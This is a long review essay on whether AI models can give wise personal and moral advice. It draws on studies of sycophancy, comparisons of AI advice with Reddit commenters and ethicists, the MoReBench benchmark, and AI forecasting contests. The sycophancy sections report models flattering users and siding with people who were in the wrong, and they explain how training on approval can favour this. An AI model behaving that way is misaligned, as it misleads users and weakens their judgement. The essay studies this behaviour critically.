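Developers can check a mathematical proof automatically, but not an answer to Joan's problem. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the proof. A model can attempt the same theorem a thousand times and get a correct verdict on each attempt, and training can then make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can check computer code in a similar way, by running it to see whether it passes a set of tests.

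Suppose a model advises Joan to keep her father at home and hire a night carer. It may take a year to find out how that goes, and Joan has closed the conversation by then, so the developer probably never learns the result. If her father has had a contented year and one bad fall, Joan may think she chose well while her brother thinks she was reckless. Neither of them can know how he would have fared in a care home.

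The philosopher Matt Stichter treats virtues as skills. In *Virtue as a Skill*, he explains that experience alone doesn't make people experts, because they stop improving once they reach an acceptable level unless they keep attempting things they can't yet do and look for feedback on their mistakes. His later book adds that the feedback has to be rapid, unequivocal and accurate. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* points out that learning to pilot a barge is harder than learning to drive because the feedback comes later, and that becoming an expert at picking shares is basically impossible because the market is too irregular to learn from. It asks why Stichter assumes that moral life is more like driving than like the stock market. For instance, the feedback that protesters get for supporting a just cause may be a beating from the police.

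Suppose that 60% of families who follow one kind of advice are glad of it a year later, against 55% for another kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, someone would have to follow about 1,500 families in each group, which is more than any counsellor sees. A company with hundreds of millions of users could follow that many if enough of them agreed to answer questions a year later. Money and patience could therefore reduce the delay and the privacy problem, which might give a machine an advantage over any human adviser. It would still be unclear whether being glad a year later is the right measure, since Joan might be glad simply because the decision is behind her.

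### How approval becomes flattery

Most developers don't wait a year. They use a kind of feedback that they can get at once, which is whether people like the answer. Training on this can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the following way:

1. The model writes two replies to Joan. One tells her that she has done all a daughter could and should choose the home with a clear conscience. The other points out that she hasn't said what her father wants.
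2. Joan, or someone the developer pays, picks the better reply, long before anyone knows how the decision will turn out.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the replies that people prefer.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores.

A common formula for the third step connects the scores, r, to the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B:

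P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies are otherwise equally good and 55% of people choose the flattering one, it scores about 0.2 higher. The fourth step then favours flattery unless the honest reply is at least 0.2 better in some other respect. A slight preference among raters can affect millions of conversations without anyone intending it.

There is good evidence that people prefer such replies, at least up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with different versions of an AI system. On five-point scales, they rated a version designed to be objective lower than the ordinary version, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) that most users who could choose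 between styles preferred a sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

The best-known experiments on the effects of sycophancy are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 language models with people. Across requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them. The flattery was often subtle. In one example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for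 personal advice* (2026), a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past, over eight rounds, with either a sycophantic model that affirmed their actions or one that did not. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. Two further experiments found larger effects among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in written scenarios. In their messages to the other party, 75% of people who had received the less sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest. Yet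 people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher.

Part of the gap may be due to the effect of criticism, because the flattering model was compared with one that disapproved, not with a neutral one. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who came away surer of themselves may have been right. The written scenarios are stronger evidence that judgement got worse, because a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

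Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with an AI system. A label stating that the system might validate them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably reduce the system's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

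Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others received no AI advice. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand or alongside the study, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

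Both findings could be true. A flattering adviser can still pass on useful facts, and someone dividing up an investment has less pride at stake than someone who has just shouted at his sister. Joan's decision involves both practical questions and pride. She would probably gain from learning what a night carer costs, even if the model also encouraged her to think her brother was being unreasonable.

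When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people disliked a version that was more objective than usual. These results suggest that people like roughly the amount of flattery that current models give them. That is what one would expect if developers had trained the models on approval, but it doesn't prove that they did. Cheng and colleagues think such training has "likely" made models more sycophantic, but their experiments tested the effects of finished models rather than different ways of training them.

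### Reasons to think training could work

The feedback problem looks less serious because models get most of their knowledge from human writing. Johnson and colleagues point out that much folk wisdom consists of heuristics that cultures have developed and handed down over generations. People tried things, some of which went badly, and passed on what they had learned in proverbs, novels and letters to their children. A model trained on this writing gets the results of much slow feedback without waiting for it. It also picks up people's mistakes, as children do when they learn from others.

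Some evidence suggests that models already have better judgement than they usually show. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that a model becomes more critical when it is made to begin its reply with "wait a minute". Johnson and colleagues cite a similar result for asking a model whether it could be wrong. These words add no knowledge about people or their quarrels, so the model must already have been able to produce the more critical reply. At least part of the problem is therefore which replies training has favoured, and that should be easier to correct than a lack of ability.

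It is less clear that training in mathematics will carry over to wisdom. A model that practises proofs may learn to detect a mistake and start again, which is a form of metacognition. But Johnson and colleagues distinguish checking one's reasoning on a well-defined task from coordinating conflicting points of view. A model could be very good at finding faulty steps in proofs and still fail to detect that it has only one side's account of a dispute.

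Developers can also reward some parts of good reasoning without knowing how a decision turns out. For example, a rater can see immediately whether a reply to Joan considers her father's point of view. Rewarding this would directly counter sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. However, the model might learn to add a sentence about her father's feelings to every reply and otherwise answer as before. To guard against this, developers could change the case so that her father now wants to move, and reward the model only if its advice changes too. To test the approach fairly, they could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for its answers and the other for both its answers and its reasoning, and compare them on cases unlike any in their training.

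People also get poor feedback about how to live, and some become wise anyway. Stichter notes that a coach won't always be there, so learners have to monitor their own performance. Perhaps a model could do the same by criticising its own advice. But most people don't seem to grow wiser over the decades, so the human example shows only that learning from poor feedback is possible. Self-criticism also depends on already having some idea of good judgement, and a model that got its idea from people's approval might rate its own flattering advice highly.

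Matching good human advice is therefore a more realistic goal for current methods than far exceeding it. A model might still do better than any single adviser by combining what many people know and never getting tired or impatient. But to train it to judge better than the wisest people, someone would have to recognise the better judgement, and Johnson and colleagues leave open how humans could know that a machine's wisdom had exceeded their own. Mathematicians can accept a proof that none of them could have found, because a program can check it. The closest equivalent for advice like Joan's would be to follow thousands of families for years and ask them whether the advice had been good, though they would mean different things by "good".

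## How AI advice and moral reasoning compare with people's

It can take years to find out whether a decision like Joan's was a good one, so researchers who test AI advice usually ask people to rate the advice instead. Language models have done well in these ratings since 2023. The strength of this evidence depends on who wrote the competing advice, who did the rating, and details such as the length of the replies.

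### Advice from strangers online

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared AI advice with some of the best advice on Reddit. They took 50 requests for help from a forum about self-discipline that has more than two million members. For each request, they collected the top-voted comment and another near the top, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, write their own replies. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, counselling and personal training. Without knowing which replies came from a machine, the raters scored each one from 1 to 7 on six statements, for example that it was likely to be effective. They also ranked the four replies twice, once for overall quality and once for how much good the advice would do over several months.

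Both models' replies beat both Reddit comments on all six statements and in both rankings. The replies' lead grew when raters thought about the longer term. Raters often guessed correctly that the models' replies came from AI but still preferred them.

GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery, although GPT-5 was newer and did better on general tests of ability. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and reasoning doesn't automatically produce better advice. Two models that the rankings could not reliably separate are weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4o was also well known for its manner, and many users had publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back, so raters may have liked its tone more than its judgement. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that more capable models will give wiser advice.

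Length may explain part of the models' lead over people. In a second study, with 49 new raters and 25 of the same requests, an AI model edited the top Reddit comments in two ways. When it found and filled gaps itself, the comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317 and came first in the overall ranking, ahead of edited versions of GPT-4o's replies. When it made only the changes the first raters had asked for, the comments stayed at about 120 words and came last. The content changed too, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content. But raters who reward thoroughness would produce this pattern, and GPT-4o's original replies, at 191 words, were also much longer than the comments they beat.

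The models may also have seen some of the requests and their answers in training, since the requests dated from 2022 to 2024. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 20 requests from November 2025, and GPT-4o again did better than the top comment. This was a modest check, because the raters this time were three of the paper's own authors, but memorization doesn't look like the main explanation for the result.

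The comparison group is a bigger limitation. Reddit commenters are unpaid, are answering strangers, and probably give each reply little attention. Beating the best of their comments matters, because many people would otherwise look for help on a forum, but it doesn't show that a model gives better advice than a friend who has known Joan's father for twenty years. The choice of forum also matters, because people bring different kinds of problems to different forums. Someone who wants to stop scrolling on their phone at two in the morning already knows what they want and needs coaching to do it, whereas Joan needs help with values that conflict.

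### Columnists and ethicists

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) set a harder test in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, comparing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with a professional ethicist's. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. All 20 had appeared after GPT-4's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's other replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters, who did not know who had written each answer, were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy).

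When raters scored the replies one at a time, Meincke and colleagues found no difference in usefulness between Appiah's and GPT-4's. When raters had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among people recruited online (60%) and too small to be reliable among students (51%). Experts chose GPT-4 in 55.5% of cases, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the result is weak evidence of what ethics experts think.

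Other comparisons had similar results but weaker safeguards. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source. According to Meincke and colleagues, the participants thought GPT-4's evaluations were better than those of undergraduate philosophy students. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people, and preferred it to Appiah's. But some of the columns in that study may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke and colleagues ruled that out in their own comparison, which used the older GPT-4, and found that it was roughly level with Appiah.

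Matching a distinguished philosopher like Appiah may be a lower standard than it sounds, because he has to write something that newspaper readers will enjoy and can't ask letter writers about details they left out. He is also only one ethicist, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that ethicists disagree about particular cases and general principles. A model that matched Appiah might still look foolish to a colleague of his. Raters also judged how useful the advice seemed, which depends partly on the writing. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language and structure affect how intelligent models seem in tests of this kind.

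People also rate the same advice differently once they know where it came from. In a further experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants saw:

| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 47% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 54% |

The fall from 54% to 47% shows that some people marked the advice down only because a machine wrote it. The rise from 27% to 47% is harder to interpret because people who saw only the dilemma were asked whom they would rather consult, while the others were asked which reply was more useful. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people became less favorable to the AI after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice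 was abstract.

### Tidy cases and messy ones

Psychologists have long used situational judgement tests, which describe an awkward situation, usually at work, and list several possible responses. A person scores well by agreeing with experts about which responses are best. In 2024 Mittelstädt and colleagues gave such a test to five chatbots and 276 people, and three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. This was surprising at the time, but the test now seems easy because it supplies the options, which people in real situations usually have to think of themselves.

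Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to find out how much help such tests give. They compared six models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with people on two sets of 12 dilemmas. The models and the people had to do five things:

1. Pick out the facts that matter morally.
2. Decide how much weight each one deserves.
3. Explain why it matters.
4. Reach an overall judgement.
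5. Name any further information they would want.

Nearly 600 members of the public then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers had kept only the best of the four to six human answers they collected for each dilemma. The first 12 dilemmas came from published research and had already been stripped of nearly everything irrelevant. No model did worse than the human answers at any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest lead at picking out what matters. Kilov and colleagues estimate that raters would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

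The second set was new, and the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and removed words such as "steal" that make the stakes obvious. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at picking out what matters. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list over a person's only about 41% of the time. The other three models did about as well as people. Once a model had found the relevant facts, it reasoned about them as well as people did.

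This fits Hursthouse's point that wise people notice what others miss. When Joan types a clear summary for a model, she has already done much of the noticing herself. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may no longer apply to the best systems. The experiment still shows that a model's success on tidy cases is poor evidence that it will do well on messy ones.

In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, and raters did not think they were any better than ordinary people's answers. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas. Or ordinary raters may be unable to recognise better moral reasoning, in which case they couldn't recognise it in a machine either. This possibility weakens every study in this area that relies on ratings from members of the public.

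Other research has found that irrelevant details can change a model's answer. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite a test of social norms in video, where models did far worse than people. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about work, friends, partners and family to eight models. They found, for example, that a model answering in English "as a native Korean speaker" recommends confronting the other person more often than the same model does when answering in Korean. A model's view of what suits a Korean family should not depend on how someone phrases the instruction, though good advice may well differ between Seoul and Boston.

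### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, scores how models reason about moral problems, regardless of what they conclude. It contains 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI agent has to decide by itself whether, for example, to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet, or mistakes it should avoid, and gave each a weight from −3 to 3. Another AI model then judges which criteria the reasoning meets.

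In the first results, 14 models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing competing considerations. In one scenario about AI chess tutors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that pupils who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse at the next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to promise a balanced analysis and then recommend a compromise without specifying what anyone should do. When told to reason within a particular moral theory, models scored higher with Kant's ethics (66%) and utilitarianism (65%) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58%), the tradition that most emphasizes practical wisdom.

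*MoReBench* also provides some of the missing evidence on how intelligence and wisdom are related in machines. The models' scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge and reasoning (between −.25 and .22). This looks much like the weak correlation in people. However, with only 14 models, a measured correlation of .2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.4 to .7. The benchmark also scored the models' written reasoning, and smaller models often did better than larger ones, probably because they wrote out more steps and so met more criteria. Some of the scores may therefore measure how much a model writes down.

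Zhu and Lazar think the test makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar then had AI models check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test against the test's rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. The models rewrote 44% of them in more general terms. With the revised criteria, average scores across 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

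A model can know a consideration and leave it out of its answer, as any sensible adviser does. But the paper's results also show the opposite problem. Four small models covered 81 to 86% of the philosophers' points when they wrote lists, but only 53 to 58% when they had to analyse the case. Knowing what might matter is evidently easy, even for a model that runs on a laptop. On the rewritten test, a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89, about the same as GPT-5.4, so the test can't be measuring much of what separates a good adviser from a mediocre one. It supports the modest claim that models can list moral considerations about as well as philosophers can, but it doesn't show how well they weigh them.

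Neither paper properly tests people on the same task as the models. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's. The original researchers had experts write about 500 words of reasoning on 30 of the cases, to check that the criteria distinguished good work from bad. The work the experts intended to be good averaged 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Models scored 71 out of 100, but this doesn't show that they reason better than moral philosophers. The cases were different, models often write more than 500 words, and the published scoring formula can produce negative scores, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. A fairly small study could settle the matter by having philosophers and models answer the same cases at the same length.

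### Wisdom tests for models

A more direct approach would be to give models the tests that psychologists use to measure wisdom in people, as Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2024. Published scores are hard to find. Nobody can yet compare a leading model's score on the Berlin dilemmas with those of ordinary people, or of people whose acquaintances had called them wise.

A current model would probably do very well on the Berlin test, because the test mostly rewards noticing considerations, which even small models do easily on MoReBench, and because its criteria have been in print for decades. A person who mentions without being asked that values differ and the future is uncertain shows something about how they think, but a model may mention both because it has read hundreds of descriptions of wise answers.

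A test has construct validity if it measures what its name suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains why a test's validity for people can't be assumed to hold for models. When researchers apply psychologists' statistical methods to models' test results, the "ability" they extract is often a proxy for model size. People don't vary a thousandfold in size as models do, so the same analysis of their scores could not produce this result. Kearns also cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem or rewording a question shifted models' scores a great deal, whereas a changed name would stump few people who could solve the original problem.

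So a wisdom test would have to be validated again for machines. One way would be to check whether models with higher scores give advice that people are still glad of a year later, and whether the scores hold when names and wording change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), discussing work by Haas and colleagues on how to evaluate moral competence, argues that good answers alone are not enough, which matters most for a model that will act on its own.

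### What happens to people who take the advice

Ratings show what people think of advice before they have tried it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked 2,302 people in Britain for two to three weeks. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

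Of those who discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 76% later reported following its advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, who also received advice, such as gardening tips. Among those who discussed a problem, the rate stayed above 60% even when the problem was serious or the advice had large consequences. It was slightly higher when the model had personal information about the user (78% against 74%). These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

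Following the advice did not make people noticeably happier. Those who had discussed a problem felt a little worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Luettgau and colleagues reported this as a lack of benefit, which is accurate for well-being over a few weeks, but good advice doesn't always make people feel better that soon. If a model persuaded someone to have a mole checked or to apologise to a sister, the benefit might not show up in a mood questionnaire, or might even look like harm. The trial also had no group that took the same problems to a friend or a counsellor, so we can't tell from it whether people's advice would have done better.

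The study found little sign of harm. An automatic filter removed dangerous replies before anyone saw them, and the researchers estimate that without the filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one. But each participant had only one filtered conversation, and people who are in serious distress or who talk to a chatbot for hours every night might have a very different experience.

People don't follow AI advice unconditionally. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. This is only a partial safeguard, because language models are very good at producing reasons that sound convincing.

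Advice can also change what a person cares about while they decide. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models. On a standard questionnaire afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values, especially success and status, and less to values that concern other people. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and was similar for all three models. People's opinion of the model did not predict who shifted.

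The shift had almost gone by the next dilemma, which people tackled without AI. That is reassuring about people's characters, but a brief shift can still affect a lasting decision. If Joan talks to a model on Sunday evening and signs the care home's contract on Monday morning, she will already have committed her father to the home by the time her values return to normal on Tuesday. The shift may not be bad, since someone as worn out as Joan may have been giving her own needs too little weight. Talking to a human friend might also have shifted people's values just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

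### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

An adviser can recommend what you would have chosen for reasons you reject, or share your reasons and reach the opposite decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which matters more to people. They measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each of them. Suppose a user who puts close relationships above achievement asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children:

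| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer |
| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The money is how you will care for them in the long run |

Over eight dilemmas, people most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with about 32% for the one that agreed with them completely and 30% for the one that shared only their decision. This suggests that people don't just want flattery. They may have found it useful to hear the case against their inclination from someone who cared about the same things, which is what a wise friend often provides. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's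 "own" decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people who chose this adviser may already have preferred the option it recommended, such as the promotion.

The preference weakened when people imagined giving the advisers a job to do, and people became warier as the job gave the AI more control. When they were asked whom they would consult, 12% of their choices were for no adviser. This rose to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. So people seem to distinguish on their own between giving wise advice and acting wisely, and a high rating for advice doesn't carry over to action.

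### Which people AI advice already matches

The evidence is good for some comparisons and missing for others:

| Compared with | Where AI advice stands | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted strangers on Reddit | Better, in the judgement of people who advise for a living (Kumar and colleagues) | AI replies were longer, and the requests were about self-discipline |
| Ordinary adults | As good or better on tidy dilemmas, and mixed on messy ones (Kilov and colleagues) | Members of the public did the rating, and the models are old |
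| A newspaper ethicist | About level (Meincke and colleagues) | One columnist and very few expert raters |
| Moral philosophers | About as good at listing considerations (Zhu and Lazar) | No fair test of weighing them |
| A counsellor who has time and can ask questions | Unknown | These studies did not include one |
| People whom others call wise, or an ethics committee | Unknown | These studies did not include them |

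A single written reply from an AI to an everyday problem is already as good as or better than what most people could get from a stranger or an average acquaintance. The counsellors in Kumar and colleagues' study rated advice but gave none, so the study did not compare a model's advice with theirs.

When AI and people make the same mistake, a study comparing their advice can rate them as equal. According to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), both people and chatbots are much more likely to suggest doing something extra than giving something up. Joan's friends and ChatGPT might all tell her to join a carers' group, keep a diary and take up yoga, when she needs to stop doing her brother's share of the visits.

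The most important missing comparison is with a counsellor, and the present method is badly suited to it. Raters score one reply to a fixed account of the problem, whereas a good counsellor would spend most of the first hour asking Joan questions. Allowing questions would not necessarily favour the counsellor, since four of the six models in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment were better than ordinary people at naming what else they would need to know. Researchers could let a model and a counsellor each talk to Joan, and test whether the model asks the right question and changes its advice when she answers.

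## How AI judgement holds up when outcomes are known

Ordinary raters may be unable to recognise better judgement, but some judgements can be checked against what happens. If a model estimates a 70% chance that Joan's father will fall again before Easter, she will know by then whether he did. Researchers have used outcomes like this to test how well AI systems predict events and assess their own limits. Others have given the systems open-ended work and checked whether they could identify what mattered in it.

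### How contests score a forecast

A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, since the event was always going to happen or not. Contests therefore give each forecast a penalty that depends on how far it was from the outcome. The simplest is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Joan's father falls, the forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if he doesn't, it scores 0.49. An adviser who said 90% would score 0.01 if he falls and 0.81 if he doesn't.

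The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of a fall is 70%, the first adviser's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The bolder adviser's is 0.25, the same as anyone gets by answering 50% to every question.

A good forecasting score means little by itself, because some questions are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so the useful comparison is between forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between people and AI systems, bases its model leaderboard on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. This penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score, whose penalty can't exceed 1. If a forecaster calls something impossible and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

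### Bots against professional forecasters

The AI systems in these contests are usually leading language models inside a program that helps them do research. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 such bots answered 297 questions in the spring 2026 contest, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared them as a team with the top ten bots on the leaderboard.

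*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals for each season. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
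| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On Metaculus's usual scale, a 20-point gap on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between assigning 73% and 60% to the outcome that occurred. Measured the same way, the summer gap is less than a fifth of a percentage point. So the professionals had a large lead in mid-2025 and almost none a year later.

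Some of the widening in early 2025 may be due to Metaculus adding numerical and multiple-choice questions that year, since professionals tend to lead by more on those. But the Tesla question is numerical, so the organisers did not close the gap by returning to yes-or-no questions.

Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so a tie in one season doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Either could have a modest advantage, though a lead of 20 points looks very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Only the better bots were level with the professionals, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

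The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By November, Alexander (2026) had cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

The Cup's leaderboard rewards persistence as well as accuracy, so a high place is less impressive than it sounds. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among those. With enough bots in a contest, one of them may also do well by luck.

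A third comparison is disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024, when superforecasters last answered questions for this benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it admits that its sample is small.

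Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a more awkward problem for both sides. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. That price is already a good forecast, so a model could do well by repeating it. Dominus found no entry among the 527, including the superforecasters' median, that reliably beat the price. Metaculus's comparison is better evidence because professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

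De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's because models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from life experience. But he now believes forecasting needs less judgement than he used to think. People often rely on judgement when a proper analysis would take too long, and a model can do that analysis. For one question, the company's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

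If he is right, the bots have caught up partly by doing more research, so their success is weaker evidence of wisdom than it looks. Joan has no reason to care how a good forecast was made. But research helps only when there is something to look up, and she can't look up how her father will feel in February.

### Knowing one's limits

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Suppose a model gives twenty statements about local care homes, each with 90% confidence. It is well calibrated if eighteen are true, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if only fourteen are.

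Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If 30% of men like Joan's father fall in a given winter, a model that gives every one of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show whether her father is one of the frail ones. Forecasters call the ability to separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones discrimination, and the Brier score measures both discrimination and calibration.

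In Metaculus's 2024 contest, the best bots were worse than the professionals at both, and the bots' probabilities often contradicted each other. *Can AI outpredict humans?* describes a check on questions where one event, A, could happen in only two ways, B and C, which could not both occur. The probabilities of B and C should add up to the probability of A. Their sum was 1.02 times the probability of A for the professionals and 1.24 times for the top bot team. At that team's ratio, a bot that gave Joan's father a 30% chance of falling this year would give chances of a first fall before July and a first fall from July onward that added up to 37%.

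Bots must have improved since then, because a forecaster that is often badly overconfident cannot match professionals on a logarithmic score. This is encouraging evidence about the whole system, including any corrections its makers have added, but weaker evidence about the model Joan opens on her phone. De Neufville still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability, though he says the same of people.

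Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 language models without any such help on sixty problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one correct answer. Every problem also had a second version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't. Each model answered every version several times.

The models solved 59% of the problems without the irrelevant passage. Adding it lowered their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate to begin with but lost about as much as the others. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the passage still did as much harm. The wrong answers followed from the written reasoning about as often as before, so a reader who checked only whether an answer was complete and consistent would have missed the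 mistake.
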